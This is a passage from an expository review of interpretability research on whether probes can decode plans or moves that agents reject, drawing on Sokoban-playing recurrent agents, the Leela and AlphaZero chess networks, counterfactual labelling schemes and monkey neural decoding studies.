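Bush and colleagues needed no database because they let the agent play and labelled the squares from the record. At every step of an episode, they gave each square a push label, which is the direction in which a box next leaves the square, and an approach label, which is the direction of the agent's next step onto it. Either label is "never" if the event doesn't happen in the rest of the episode. The labels change as the agent moves, so once it steps onto a square, that square's approach label becomes the direction of its next visit, or "never" if it doesn't return.

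The training episodes contain 106,600 steps, which gives about 6.8 million labelled squares for each of the two labels. The test episodes contain another 25,700 steps. The researchers took the activations after the last of the three ticks in each step and trained separate probes for each of the three layers. The smallest probes receive only the activations at the square they classify. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, with only the square's contents as input, such as a wall, a box or a target.

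Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could score high accuracy by giving that answer everywhere. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

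and macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so "never" counts for no more than "left". These are the scores for the smallest probes on the agent's second layer:

| Label | Approach, from activations | Approach, from raw board | Push, from activations | Push, from raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.82 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
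| Left | 0.83 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Right | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

The raw-board baseline does almost as well as the activations on "never", because it gives that answer nearly everywhere, but it mostly fails to predict the directions. A baseline that sees a 3×3 patch of the board improves to between 0.40 and 0.42 on the push directions, still far below the smallest probe on the activations. So the activations at a single square contain good information about which way a box will leave it, which isn't obvious from the nearby board. Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's route by adding the probes' weights to its activations, so the agent uses at least some of the information the probes detect.

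### What "never" covers

Suppose the agent can push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. It works out both and takes the short one. The squares on the short route get directions as their push labels. Those on the long route get "never" if no box crosses them later, as do walls and empty corners that no box could usefully enter. The training labels therefore put the rejected route in the same class as irrelevant squares, just as the chess labels group rejected moves with the 27 that the agent never considered.

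The Sokoban probe has one advantage over the chess probe because it classifies each square separately. The directions it predicts don't share a fixed total across the board, so it could mark two routes for the same box at once. Only the labels discourage it from doing so. Any direction it marks on a route the agent didn't take counts as an error during training and lowers the macro F1 score in testing.

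Even so, about 7% to 9% of the push directions the probe gives on the second layer don't match the label. Some of these may belong to a route the agent was weighing against the one it took, and others to a plan it held at that step and later dropped, which Bush and colleagues observed in individual episodes. The rest may be misreadings. The macro F1 score counts them all as the same mistake, so a probe that picked up more of the agent's alternatives would score lower.

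Bush and colleagues also tried other labels. A simpler version kept "never" but merged the four directions into one label, "again". Scores rose only mildly, which suggests that the agent represents directions and not just which squares it will use. They suggest that the small gain may come from cases where the agent knows it will use a square but is unsure what it will do there. They also tried labelling the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives, and the smallest probes did somewhat worse on both. These comparisons support their choice of labels for describing the agent's future behaviour. But every alternative also comes from the record of what the agent did, and gives a square on a rejected route the same label as a wall.

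## When can an abandoned plan be read anyway?

A probe trained only on what an agent did can sometimes reveal a plan the agent gave up. Bush and colleagues ran their Sokoban probes on the opening moments of hand-built levels. In several levels, the probes decoded one route for a box, then a different one a few ticks or steps later, and the agent carried out only the second. The training data labelled squares on dropped routes "never", just as it labelled walls. These readings are therefore the best evidence against the simple claim that chosen-move probes can't detect alternatives.

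### A route that appears and then vanishes

In one level, the shortest route for pushing a box to its target runs down a corridor. After the first tick, the probe decodes a plan to take this route. The plan can't work, because the box would block the corridor and the agent could no longer get round to the side it has to push from. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the first one in the decoded plan.

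At the first three ticks of another level, the probe decodes a plan to push two boxes to the same target. One of those boxes can't reach any other target. At the fourth and fifth ticks, the plan for the other box switches to a free target.

Bush and colleagues show five levels of each type. They designed the levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples establish that the agent revises its plans but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

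The experimenters also forced some revisions by adding a wall across the route the probe had decoded, after the agent's first step. Over the following steps, the decoded plan changed to a route around the wall. In this case, the experimenters know which plan the agent dropped, when, and why. Removing a wall to open a shorter route worked less reliably. The plan switched to the shorter route in three of the five levels shown and stayed the same in the other two.

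### Extra time before the first move

For a broader test, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. Each step runs three ticks, so the agent got 15 extra ticks of computation before it could move. After every tick, they compared the decoded plan with what the agent went on to do. Early readings matched the agent's eventual behaviour less well than later ones, with the macro F1 score rising over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

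The agent might produce that rise by replacing bad routes with better ones, or only by completing unfinished ones, since its routes grow outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The early activations might also store plans in a form that the probe decodes poorly. An average over 1,000 episodes can't separate these explanations.

A second, more successful experiment used levels in which one box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a reward but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The researchers made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed no pauses for corridors of 2 squares, one pause for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14.

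The paper follows five of the longest levels in detail. At the third tick, the probe decodes the short-sighted push. Without pauses, the agent makes that push and fails. With five pauses, the decoded path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor until it reaches the entrance. The plan then changes to pushing the first box out of the way, and the agent solves the level.

The probe was right that the agent had that plan at the third tick, as shown by the agent carrying it out if it has to move then. This behavior is much firmer evidence than a decoded route that merely looks sensible.

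### Steering the agent onto the longer route

If the probe has learned how the agent represents a plan, adding the probe's weights to the activations should create a new one. Bush and colleagues tested this on levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In 200 levels, the agent had to walk one of the routes to reach the boxes, and in another 200, it had to push a box along one of them. Each set was made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

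At every step, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route. They also added the weights for one direction at the first square of the long route, until the agent had made the first move of that route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

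| Layer changed | Walking route, probe weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of weights. The random results for walking routes have standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some random weights must have worked quite often. Presumably, disturbing the activations along the short route is sometimes enough to drive the agent off it. The contrast is clearest for box routes in layer 3, at 80.6% against 4.1% for random weights.

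The researchers wrote a direction at only one square of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. In the examples they show, the probe decodes the whole long route after four steps. The agent therefore represents a route it would normally reject in the same way as the routes it took, which the probe was trained on. But the researchers put the long route into the agent's plan, so this doesn't show that the agent had been considering it beforehand.

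Steering could also substitute for thinking time. On 200 levels similar to those with the corridors, the agent solves none without a pause. Adding a direction at the corridor entrance that made the agent plan to walk in let it solve some of them, and this worked well in layer 2. A direction for the box did no better than random weights in layer 2, but worked much better than the walking direction in layer 3. An experimenter who tried only one layer could easily have concluded that one of the two directions had no effect.

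### Why the probe can read a plan the agent drops

Suppose the activations at a square contain a "push right" signal whenever the agent's current plan sends a box off that square to the right. Suppose the agent carries out 85% of these plans, and the square is labeled "never" in the other 15%. When the signal is present, the probe minimizes its loss by assigning 85% to "right" and 15% to "never". Its top prediction is therefore always "right", even when the agent is about to abandon the plan.

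If the agent carried out only 30% of its plans, the same training would lead the probe to output "never". A dropped plan would then show up only as a raised probability for "right". This suggests training the probe on activations from late in the decision, when the agent carries out most of its plans, and then applying it to earlier activations. Bush and colleagues did roughly this, perhaps without intending to. Their training episodes averaged about 36 steps, and they saved the activations from every step, so most of their examples probably come from after the agent had settled on a plan.

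A probe trained on late activations can read a plan from earlier ones only if the network represents tentative and final plans in the same way. The corridor levels are good evidence that this is true in this agent. Some levels from which the researchers removed the agent, leaving only walls, boxes and targets, are also good evidence. The network still formed plans, and the probes decoded routes that linked boxes to targets, though nothing on the board could carry them out.

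The option must also still be in the activations when the probe reads them. In the examples so far, the dropped plan was the agent's leading plan for a while, which gave the probe a clear signal. An option that never led would be harder to find, and the examples give little evidence about whether the agent keeps a runner-up alongside its current choice for the same box.

### Reading plans without training a probe

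Each of the three layers in the Sokoban agent's memory holds 32 numbers per square. Any one of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, so there are 96 channels in all. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel in another agent of the same design and found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan. They called these path channels. For example, a high value in a box-right channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Someone who knows what each channel represents can look up the plan without training anything.

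To check that the path channels matter, the researchers erased what each group of channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference in group size doesn't fully explain the gap.

The researchers then altered the values in particular channels to change the action the agent was about to take. The scores measure how often this worked across 10,000 steps and are shown alongside results for trained probes from earlier work.

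| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |
| Channels holding only the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say the gap arises because a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is large for the agent's own movement, but for boxes it is within the reported uncertainty of 2 to 2.5 points on each figure. The agent-movement channels score low partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one. These scores measure control over the next action, so they don't directly show how well either method reads a rejected plan.

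The researchers also relied partly on the agent's behaviour to interpret the channels, comparing each one with the moves that followed. However, they didn't use those moves to fit any weights, so the readout wasn't trained to give a rejected route the same value as a wall. When they tried to predict the box-movement channels from the board and the agent's later moves, the correlation was only 66.4%. One reason they give is that the channels also represent rejected alternatives. A channel used only for rejected routes would probably have been among the 21 that they couldn't interpret.

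### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. During the agent's first step, the path channels show both routes, with similar values for "down" and "right" at the box's square.

The network then picks one by a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each direction's channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. By the end of the second step, "down" has won at the box's square, and the other route soon fades.

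To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, so the second route disappeared in the intact network because the first one suppressed it. Most of the networks they trained from other random starting points have a similar pattern of weights.

A route can lose this contest without being worse. In the two-route level, "down" wins because its channel happens to strengthen itself slightly more than the box-right channel does. In another level, the researchers gave the agent two partly built routes for a box, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. The agent chose the longer route when both had two squares left to complete, but chose the shorter one when the longer had three left and the shorter had two. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and it doesn't seem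 to compare their lengths.

A route can also disappear because it hits an obstacle. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. These values spread back along the route and erase it, which lets another route grow. The researchers looked at cases in 512 levels where part of a plan had faded sharply next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in those for imminent moves. They attribute the lower figure partly to the winner-takes-all mechanism, which also uses negative values in the channels for imminent moves. The intervention therefore helps show why the agent dropped a route.

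*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that probes gave no sign of several plans at once. But Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same trained network and found that it can represent two routes for one box at once, at least for a few ticks. They used a level designed to produce a tie, so we still don't know how often this happens in ordinary levels.

When the network represents two directions at one square, the agent sometimes plans to use both, pushing one box through the square and later pushing another through it in a different direction. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels, which the winner-takes-all mechanism doesn't affect, and moves it to the short-term channels once the first push is over. A researcher who added all the channels together could mistake two successive pushes for alternatives.

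### When to record the activations

In the two-route level, both routes are visible in the activations during the first step, and one is fading by the end of the second. A researcher who saved only the activations from just before the first push could easily find only one route. If the other had already disappeared from the activations, better labels or a more powerful probe would not help. The researcher would need to save the activations from every tick, starting at the beginning of the episode.

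Bush and colleagues saved only the last tick of each step for their training data. This catches plans that last a whole step but misses any that appear and disappear between two saved ticks. In some of their examples, the plan changes from one tick to the next, which they could see only because they also ran the trained probes on every tick of those levels. Saving all three ticks triples the amount of data, but the probe can still train on just the last tick.

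Macro F1 is a poor guide to which ticks to examine, because it counts a correct reading of an abandoned plan as an error and so favours late ticks. A researcher can do better by looking for directions that the probe predicts confidently for several ticks and then drops, especially if they form a connected route. Where possible, the researcher can also let the agent act at one of those ticks and see whether it follows the decoded plan.

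A network without ticks may revise its plan from layer to layer instead. Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between steps, and fitted a separate probe after each block. In one episode, the first block's probe decoded a plan to push two boxes to the same target, and later probes decoded a different target for one of them. They show only four episodes, and in two of them the agent hadn't found a working plan by the tenth block. Still, this case is more relevant to Leela, which also chooses its move in one pass and whose middle layers favour some moves that later layers override.

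### Candidate moves in a larger Leela network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found what supports several candidate moves in the same position without training a probe on any of them. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network than the one in Jenner and colleagues' experiments, again with search switched off.

The method replaces each part of the network with a simpler copy that imitates its output. Each copy has 16,384 features but can use only 30 on any one square, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific, such as an enemy knight or a square that a bishop can reach. The copies learn only to reproduce BT4's intermediate results. Neither the chosen move nor a solver's line serves as a label, so training doesn't push the features to ignore rejected moves.

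The researchers then pick a move and remove the active features one at a time, measuring how the move's probability changes. They can do this for the second or third choice just as easily as for the first. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and just ahead of another queen capture at 26.1%. If it plays its top choice, it rejects a winning move. (This is unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.)

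The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three features, in different layers, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that transfer reduced the probability of the checkmate to 23.4%, and suppressing the same features more strongly reduced it to 0.7%. So BT4 had computed specific support for a move it ranked second.

They also found part of the reason the move ranked second. Removing a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, far from the checkmate, raised the move's probability to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. The researchers suggest that the pawn makes White's position look safe and so biases BT4 towards cautious moves. That explanation is plausible, though it rests mainly on one position.

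To see whether different moves generally rely on different features, they took the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. They divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First choice at least 80 points ahead | 1.63% | 3 |
| First choice less than 20 points ahead | 8.39% | 15 |
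| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

When BT4's first-choice move is at least 80 percentage points more probable than its second, the second has at most 10% of the probability. Even then, a largely separate set of features in BT4 affects the second move. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

That description may be too strong. Leela scores each move from the squares where the piece starts and lands, so any two moves between different squares would tend to rely on different features, even if the network had never seriously considered one of them. A comparison with moves ranked tenth or twentieth would help tell a real candidate from any other legal move, but the paper compares only the top two. Its detailed analyses also concentrate on moves with a probability above 25%, so they probably leave out any that BT4 examined and firmly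 rejected.

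## How can labels be made for options the agent did not take?

An experimenter can get a counterfactual label for a rejected move by playing it on the agent's behalf and recording how the agent continues. If every legal move is labeled this way, rejected moves no longer have to share the label "not chosen" with moves the agent never considered. Neuroscientists have approached the same problem by training a decoder on trials that offer an animal only one option, then applying it when the animal has two.

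### Forcing the other move

For Leela, the procedure would go like this:

1. Give the network the original position, save its activations and note the move it prefers.
2. Play one of the other legal moves on the board.
3. Give the network the new position, let it choose the opponent's reply, and play that too.
4. Give the network the resulting position and record the square where its next move lands. This square is the label.
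5. Go back to the original position and repeat with the next legal move.

The probe trains on the activations from step 1, paired with the labels from step 4. Activations from step 4 would be unsuitable because the network is by then computing the move that the label records. A probe would find that move there even if the network had computed nothing about this branch while choosing its first move.

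The probe also needs an input that specifies which branch to predict. With Jenner and colleagues' bilinear probe, the experimenter can enter the rejected move's target square, and now has a label to check the prediction against. (If two pieces can move to the same square, the probe also needs the starting square.) A position with 30 legal moves takes 61 passes through the network, one for the original position and two for each move. At that rate, their 22,500 puzzles would take about 1.4 million passes, which is manageable for a network of Leela's size. Cruz has already used Leela's own continuations to select puzzles with two branches.

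The opponent's reply can make a label unreliable. If the network gives one reply a 45% probability and another 40%, a small change could switch the reply and therefore the label. The experimenter can drop such branches or record a separate label for each likely reply. If the agent samples its moves, the experimenter needs to run each branch several times or use a label that records the agent's probabilities.

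Forcing a different route is harder in Sokoban because the agent can often walk back after one forced step and take its original route. The experimenter has to stay in control until the agent is committed to the other route, for instance until it has pushed a box some way along it. If the agent's memory carries over, it still contains the plan for the original route, which may affect what the agent does next. Wiping the memory removes that influence, but it also removes any planning the agent had already done for the forced route.

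### A small example

Suppose an agent walks through mazes where it turns left or right at the first junction and up or down at the second. The experimenter saves the activations at the start, lets the agent take its preferred first turn, and records its second turn. The experimenter then puts the agent back at the start, forces the other first turn, and records the second turn again. Here are the labels for four test mazes, with the predictions of a probe given the starting activations and the first turn.

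| Maze | Branch | First turn | Label: agent's next turn | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen | Left | Up | Up |
| 1 | Forced | Right | Down | Up |
| 2 | Chosen | Right | Down | Down |
| 2 | Forced | Left | Down | Down |
| 3 | Chosen | Left | Down | Down |
| 3 | Forced | Right | Up | Down |
| 4 | Chosen | Right | Up | Up |
| 4 | Forced | Left | Up | Up |

The probe gets six of the eight rows right, or 75%, which looks respectable. But the accuracy on the unchosen branch is

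correct answers on forced branches ÷ number of forced branches = 2/4 = 50%

which is no better than guessing. This probe found the agent's actual plan and gave the same answer whichever first turn it received. It was right in mazes 2 and 4 only because the agent makes the same second turn on both branches.

That kind of overlap is probably common in chess. If Leela is about to bring a rook to h4 and the experimenter makes it play a quiet move first, it may well bring the rook to h4 on its next turn. To handle this, the experimenter can score the probe only where the two branches have different labels, or compare it with a baseline that always copies the chosen branch's label.

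A chess position with 30 legal moves has 29 unchosen branches, and most of them start with poor moves. The probe's average accuracy over all 29 would mainly measure how well it predicts what Leela does after moves that no good player would consider. It makes more sense to report accuracy separately for Leela's second choice, third choice and so on.

### What a counterfactual label means

If the agent would blunder on a branch, the counterfactual label records the blunder. The label doesn't show that the agent had already computed the continuation before reaching that branch. Once Leela receives the new position, it can use all 15 layers to compute a move from scratch, even after a first move it had never evaluated.

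Every legal move gets a counterfactual label, except the few that end the game, so the labels don't separate the moves the agent rejected from those it never considered. They can be used to test whether the activations at the original position already contain information about each continuation. Some continuations will be easy to predict from the board alone. If the forced move starts an exchange of queens, for example, the next move is probably a recapture. The probe therefore needs to outperform one trained on the raw board and one trained on the activations of a randomly initialised network.

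An experimenter could then compare the probe's results for moves that Leela ranked differently. If the probe beat its baselines by a wide margin for Leela's second choice but not for its twentieth, the network would be holding more information about some branches than others. That would be more interesting than good accuracy on all of them, though decoding a continuation from the network doesn't show that the network considered it.

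### Working out the answer by elimination

Scoring only the branches whose labels differ creates a new problem when there are just two possible answers, because a probe that has found the chosen answer can get the unchosen one right by giving the opposite.

Sion encountered a version of this problem while testing whether probes could read unchosen paths from language models. The tests used small worlds whose fixed rules supplied the labels. In the first, preregistered test, the probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice reached 0.195. A follow-up showed that identifying the chosen candidate could be enough to determine the unchosen target, so even a good score would have been hard to interpret.

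The next design used matched pairs of worlds. In both worlds, the model makes the same choice and leaves the same two candidates, B and C. The path through B continues in one world, and the path through C continues in the other. A decoder given only the choice and the candidates' names gets the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer. That answer can be right in only one of them, so the decoder's accuracy can't exceed 50%. The probe scored 52.1% over 141 families of worlds (p = 0.18), although the positive controls had worked. This result is not good evidence that the activations contained the unchosen path in a form the probe could read.

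If a pair counts as a success only when both answers are right, a decoder can succeed on 50% of pairs by guessing, rather than the 25% one might expect. The correct answers in the two worlds are opposite, so a decoder that guesses at random but always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half. Sion found this problem in simulations before collecting the data, and scored each world separately instead.

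The chess equivalent would be two positions where Leela chooses the same first move but would continue differently after the same rejected move. The positions might differ only by a pawn on a distant square. A probe that predicted the continuation correctly across many such pairs couldn't be relying on the chosen move.

### Labels from an unused solution

Experimenters who build the problem themselves may already know the alternatives. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding task, the program that generates each graph puts two correct paths in it, so the researchers know which solution was left out without forcing the model to do anything.

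The model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. A correct path has four nodes in the short version and six in the long one. The decoy also starts at node 1 and has the same length, but it ends at the wrong node. It is a better baseline than a random string of nodes because it differs from the unused solution mainly in that it doesn't solve the task.

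As well as compressing the model's activations into a code, the researchers trained a second network to compress each path into one. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

which is zero when the two codes are unrelated. Dividing the value for the unused path by the value for the decoy gives the ratios below. The researchers compared models trained to predict only the next token with models trained to predict the next two.

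| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio stays above 1 with either kind of training. In both versions of the task, the more accurate type of model also had the higher ratio. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that models which solve the task more reliably keep more information about other branches, but the evidence comes from only two types of model.

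The much lower ratios on long paths may partly come from the compression. The codebooks had at most 1,024 entries, so a code can carry at most 10 bits. Specifying the two intermediate nodes of a short path takes about 9.3 bits, since there are 26 × 25 possibilities. Specifying the four in a long path takes about 18.5 bits, so the code couldn't hold a complete long path even if the activations did.

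These labels describe the graph rather than what the model would do. To get counterfactual labels, an experimenter could write the first node of the unused path into the model's answer and let the model finish. The two kinds of label would often agree on short paths. On long ones, where the next-token model solves only 60% of problems, the model would probably stray from the path more often, and the counterfactual label would record where it went.

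### Contrasting AlphaZero's lines

An agent that uses explicit search leaves a record of the lines it examined. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used its search tree to look for chess ideas from AlphaZero that human players lack.

From a given position, they take the line that AlphaZero prefers and a line that the search explored but ranked lower, going by its estimated value or its number of visits. They run the network on the positions along both lines and save the activations. Let z⁺_t be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻_t those at the same depth in the inferior one. They then look for a vector v that solves

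minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every depth t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the entries to zero. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, as otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.) The result is a direction in the activations that scores higher all along the preferred line. If AlphaZero chose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

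One pair of lines is consistent with many possible vectors, so Schut and colleagues added more inferior lines that branch off at later points in the preferred one. They dropped pairs where the search rated both lines about equally, because AlphaZero's preference between them may have been arbitrary. They kept a vector only if a weaker version of the network could learn from positions illustrating it to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the vectors. Four grandmasters who studied positions based on the remaining vectors became better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

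The choice of negative examples is the most useful part for studying rejected alternatives. Each negative example is a line that the search is known to have visited, so it is an alternative that the full program actually rejected.

But the method doesn't show whether the network represented those lines at the original position, because the activations come from positions further down each line, after the moves have been played. And since v separates preferred lines from inferior ones, it captures what made the preferred line better but little of the inferior line's content. To study that content, one could save the activations at the original position and use the moves of the inferior lines as labels. The search's visits would show what the whole program examined, but not what the network had computed before the search began.

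### Training on forced choices

Neuroscientists can't put an animal's brain back into an earlier state and make it choose again. Wallis (2018) describes the resulting difficulty in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Neural Ensembles*. A decoder needs training examples with known answers, but nobody can observe which option an animal is thinking about while it chooses.

Forced-choice training avoids this problem by using trials that offer only one option. If only the left target is available, the experimenter can be fairly confident that the animal is preparing to reach left. The experimenter trains the decoder to recognize "left" and "right" on these trials, then applies it to trials where both targets are available. The training trials contain no options that the animal considered and rejected, so the decoder never learns to ignore such options.

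In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) used this method on two monkeys that reached for targets on a screen. Barriers blocked one target on forced trials and left both accessible on free trials. A linear decoder trained on forced trials identified the reach direction 200 milliseconds before the movement on 99% of forced trials for one monkey and 94% for the other. On free trials, it scored 96% and 88% in the larger datasets. Retraining it on free trials didn't help, which suggests that these brain areas represent a reach similarly whether or not the monkey has an alternative.

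On some free trials, the decoder first indicated one target and then the other before the monkey moved. One check on such early readings used trials where a barrier blocked one target around the time of the signal to move. If the decoder had indicated the target that became blocked, the monkey should have needed time to make a new plan. On these trials, one monkey was slower by a median of 68 milliseconds. The other was slower by 24 milliseconds, which wasn't statistically significant.

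This decoder gives a single score, with left at one end and right at the other. That works well for finding changes of mind, but a score in the middle could mean that the monkey has two plans or none.

### One plan at a time

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, avoided this ambiguity by measuring each plan separately. They recorded over 100 neurons at once in most sessions and reduced the activity to ten numbers. On one-target trials, these numbers formed a cluster for each reach direction. On two-target trials, they measured how close the activity came to each target's cluster while the monkey waited to learn which target was correct. They combined the two measurements into an index from 0 to 1, where a high value means the activity is close to both clusters.

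They also simulated what the recordings would look like if the monkeys planned both reaches at once. The table gives the share of activity with an index above 0.2.

| Activity | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials with one target | 3% | 1% |
| Real trials with two targets | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated trials with two plans at once | 84% | 87% |

The real two-target trials look much more like single plans than the simulated pairs of plans. This negative result is convincing because the simulation shows that the method would usually have detected two plans if the brain had represented them in the ways the researchers modelled. Probes for a second route in Sokoban need a similar test, for instance on levels where an experimenter has written a second route into the agent's activations.

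Earlier studies had reported that monkeys plan both reaches at once, but those studies averaged over many trials. Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey that makes only one plan per trial but usually favours the same target, and the standard averaged analysis wrongly indicated two simultaneous plans. Their real monkeys did have such preferences, with an average split of 75 to 25. Averaging over many problems could likewise make a language model appear to hold both paths at once, even if it held only one per problem but sometimes wrote out the other.

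The researchers leave open the possibility that this part of the brain can hold two plans. Their task needed no memorisation and put little time pressure on the monkeys, so making one plan and switching when necessary may have been enough.

### Values that alternate

A brain area that represents one option at a time can still represent both over the course of a decision. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis reported this in 2016 for the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging the value of rewards. As Wallis describes the experiment, two monkeys learned a set of pictures that each predicted a reward of a particular type and size. The researchers trained a classifier to identify a picture's value from the activity of usually 10 to 20 neurons, then applied it to neural activity recorded while the monkeys chose between two pictures.

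The decoded value switched back and forth between the two options, and the chosen option's value appeared more often and for longer than the rejected option's. It switched more on trials where the monkey picked the less valuable picture, and the monkeys chose faster when the chosen option was more strongly represented. The classifier's training didn't include any of these choices, so these relationships are good evidence that the switching isn't just noise in the decoder.

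*Value dynamics affect choice preparation during decision-making* (Balewski, Elston and colleagues, 2023) replicated the main findings with two monkeys and 16 pictures sorted into four groups by value. The monkeys took longer to choose when the rejected option's value was more strongly represented. The researchers also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity builds up towards a left or right response. This build-up was stronger 100 milliseconds after the orbitofrontal cortex represented the chosen option than after it represented the rejected one. That result would be expected if the alternation between options affects the choice, but the researchers didn't test this by intervening on the alternation.

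A decoder trained on value can't tell apart two options of equal value. *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* argues that the orbitofrontal cortex compares options one attribute at a time. If so, a value decoder trained on activity there might also sometimes be detecting a single attribute that usually correlates with overall value.

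The findings of alternation and of single reach plans are compatible, because in both cases the decoder mostly finds one option at a time. A single snapshot would therefore miss the rejected option much of the time, which is another reason to record a recurrent agent at every tick. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found two routes at once in the Sokoban agent's activations.

### Forced choices for artificial agents

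Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Bush and colleagues didn't use forced-choice training for their probes on Leela and the Sokoban agent, but it would be fairly easy to try in Sokoban. An experimenter could build levels where walls leave only one workable route for a box, train the probe on those, and then open a second route. On the new levels, the probe could mark the route the agent doesn't take, because it wouldn't have been trained to label that route "never".

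The main risk with forced-choice labels is that the probe learns which options are available rather than which ones the agent plans to take. If the left corridor is open in every training level where the agent goes left, and closed in all the others, "left is open" predicts the label just as well as "the agent plans to go left". A probe that learned to detect open corridors would mark both corridors whenever both were open, and the experimenter might conclude that the agent was weighing two plans.

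Some training levels should therefore have a second corridor that is open but obviously useless, such as one with no target at the end. The experimenter can also test the probe after the agent commits to a route. The rejected corridor is still open, so a probe that tracks open corridors will keep marking it, while one that tracks plans should stop. Another test is to block a route partway through, as Kaufman and colleagues did with barriers. Bush and colleagues have already shown that the Sokoban agent's decoded plan responds to added walls.

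Forced choices are harder to arrange in chess. Positions with only one legal move are rare and mostly involve a king in check, so they don't represent the positions where Leela has a real choice. Removing the other moves from Leela's output doesn't help, because the network has already finished its computation. Puzzles with one winning move are closer to forced choices, but they still contain plausible moves that the network may evaluate and reject. For Leela, a more practical way to get labels is to play the rejected move and record what the network does next.

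## What do alternative lines from an engine add?

A chess engine can supply the continuation of a rejected move without running the agent again. It also ranks the alternatives, which counterfactual labels don't do. But the ranking reflects how good the moves are, and the agent may have considered different moves. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026), who collected puzzles where Leela favours the engine's move in an earlier layer but then plays a different move.

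### Lines, scores and visit counts

Most chess engines have a multi-line mode. The user picks a number k, and the engine reports the k best first moves, each with a score and a line of best play for both sides. In *multipv UCI question*, the forum user xr_a_y quotes the standard engine protocol's rule that an engine must send all k lines together, so a researcher gets a full ranking of the k moves each time.

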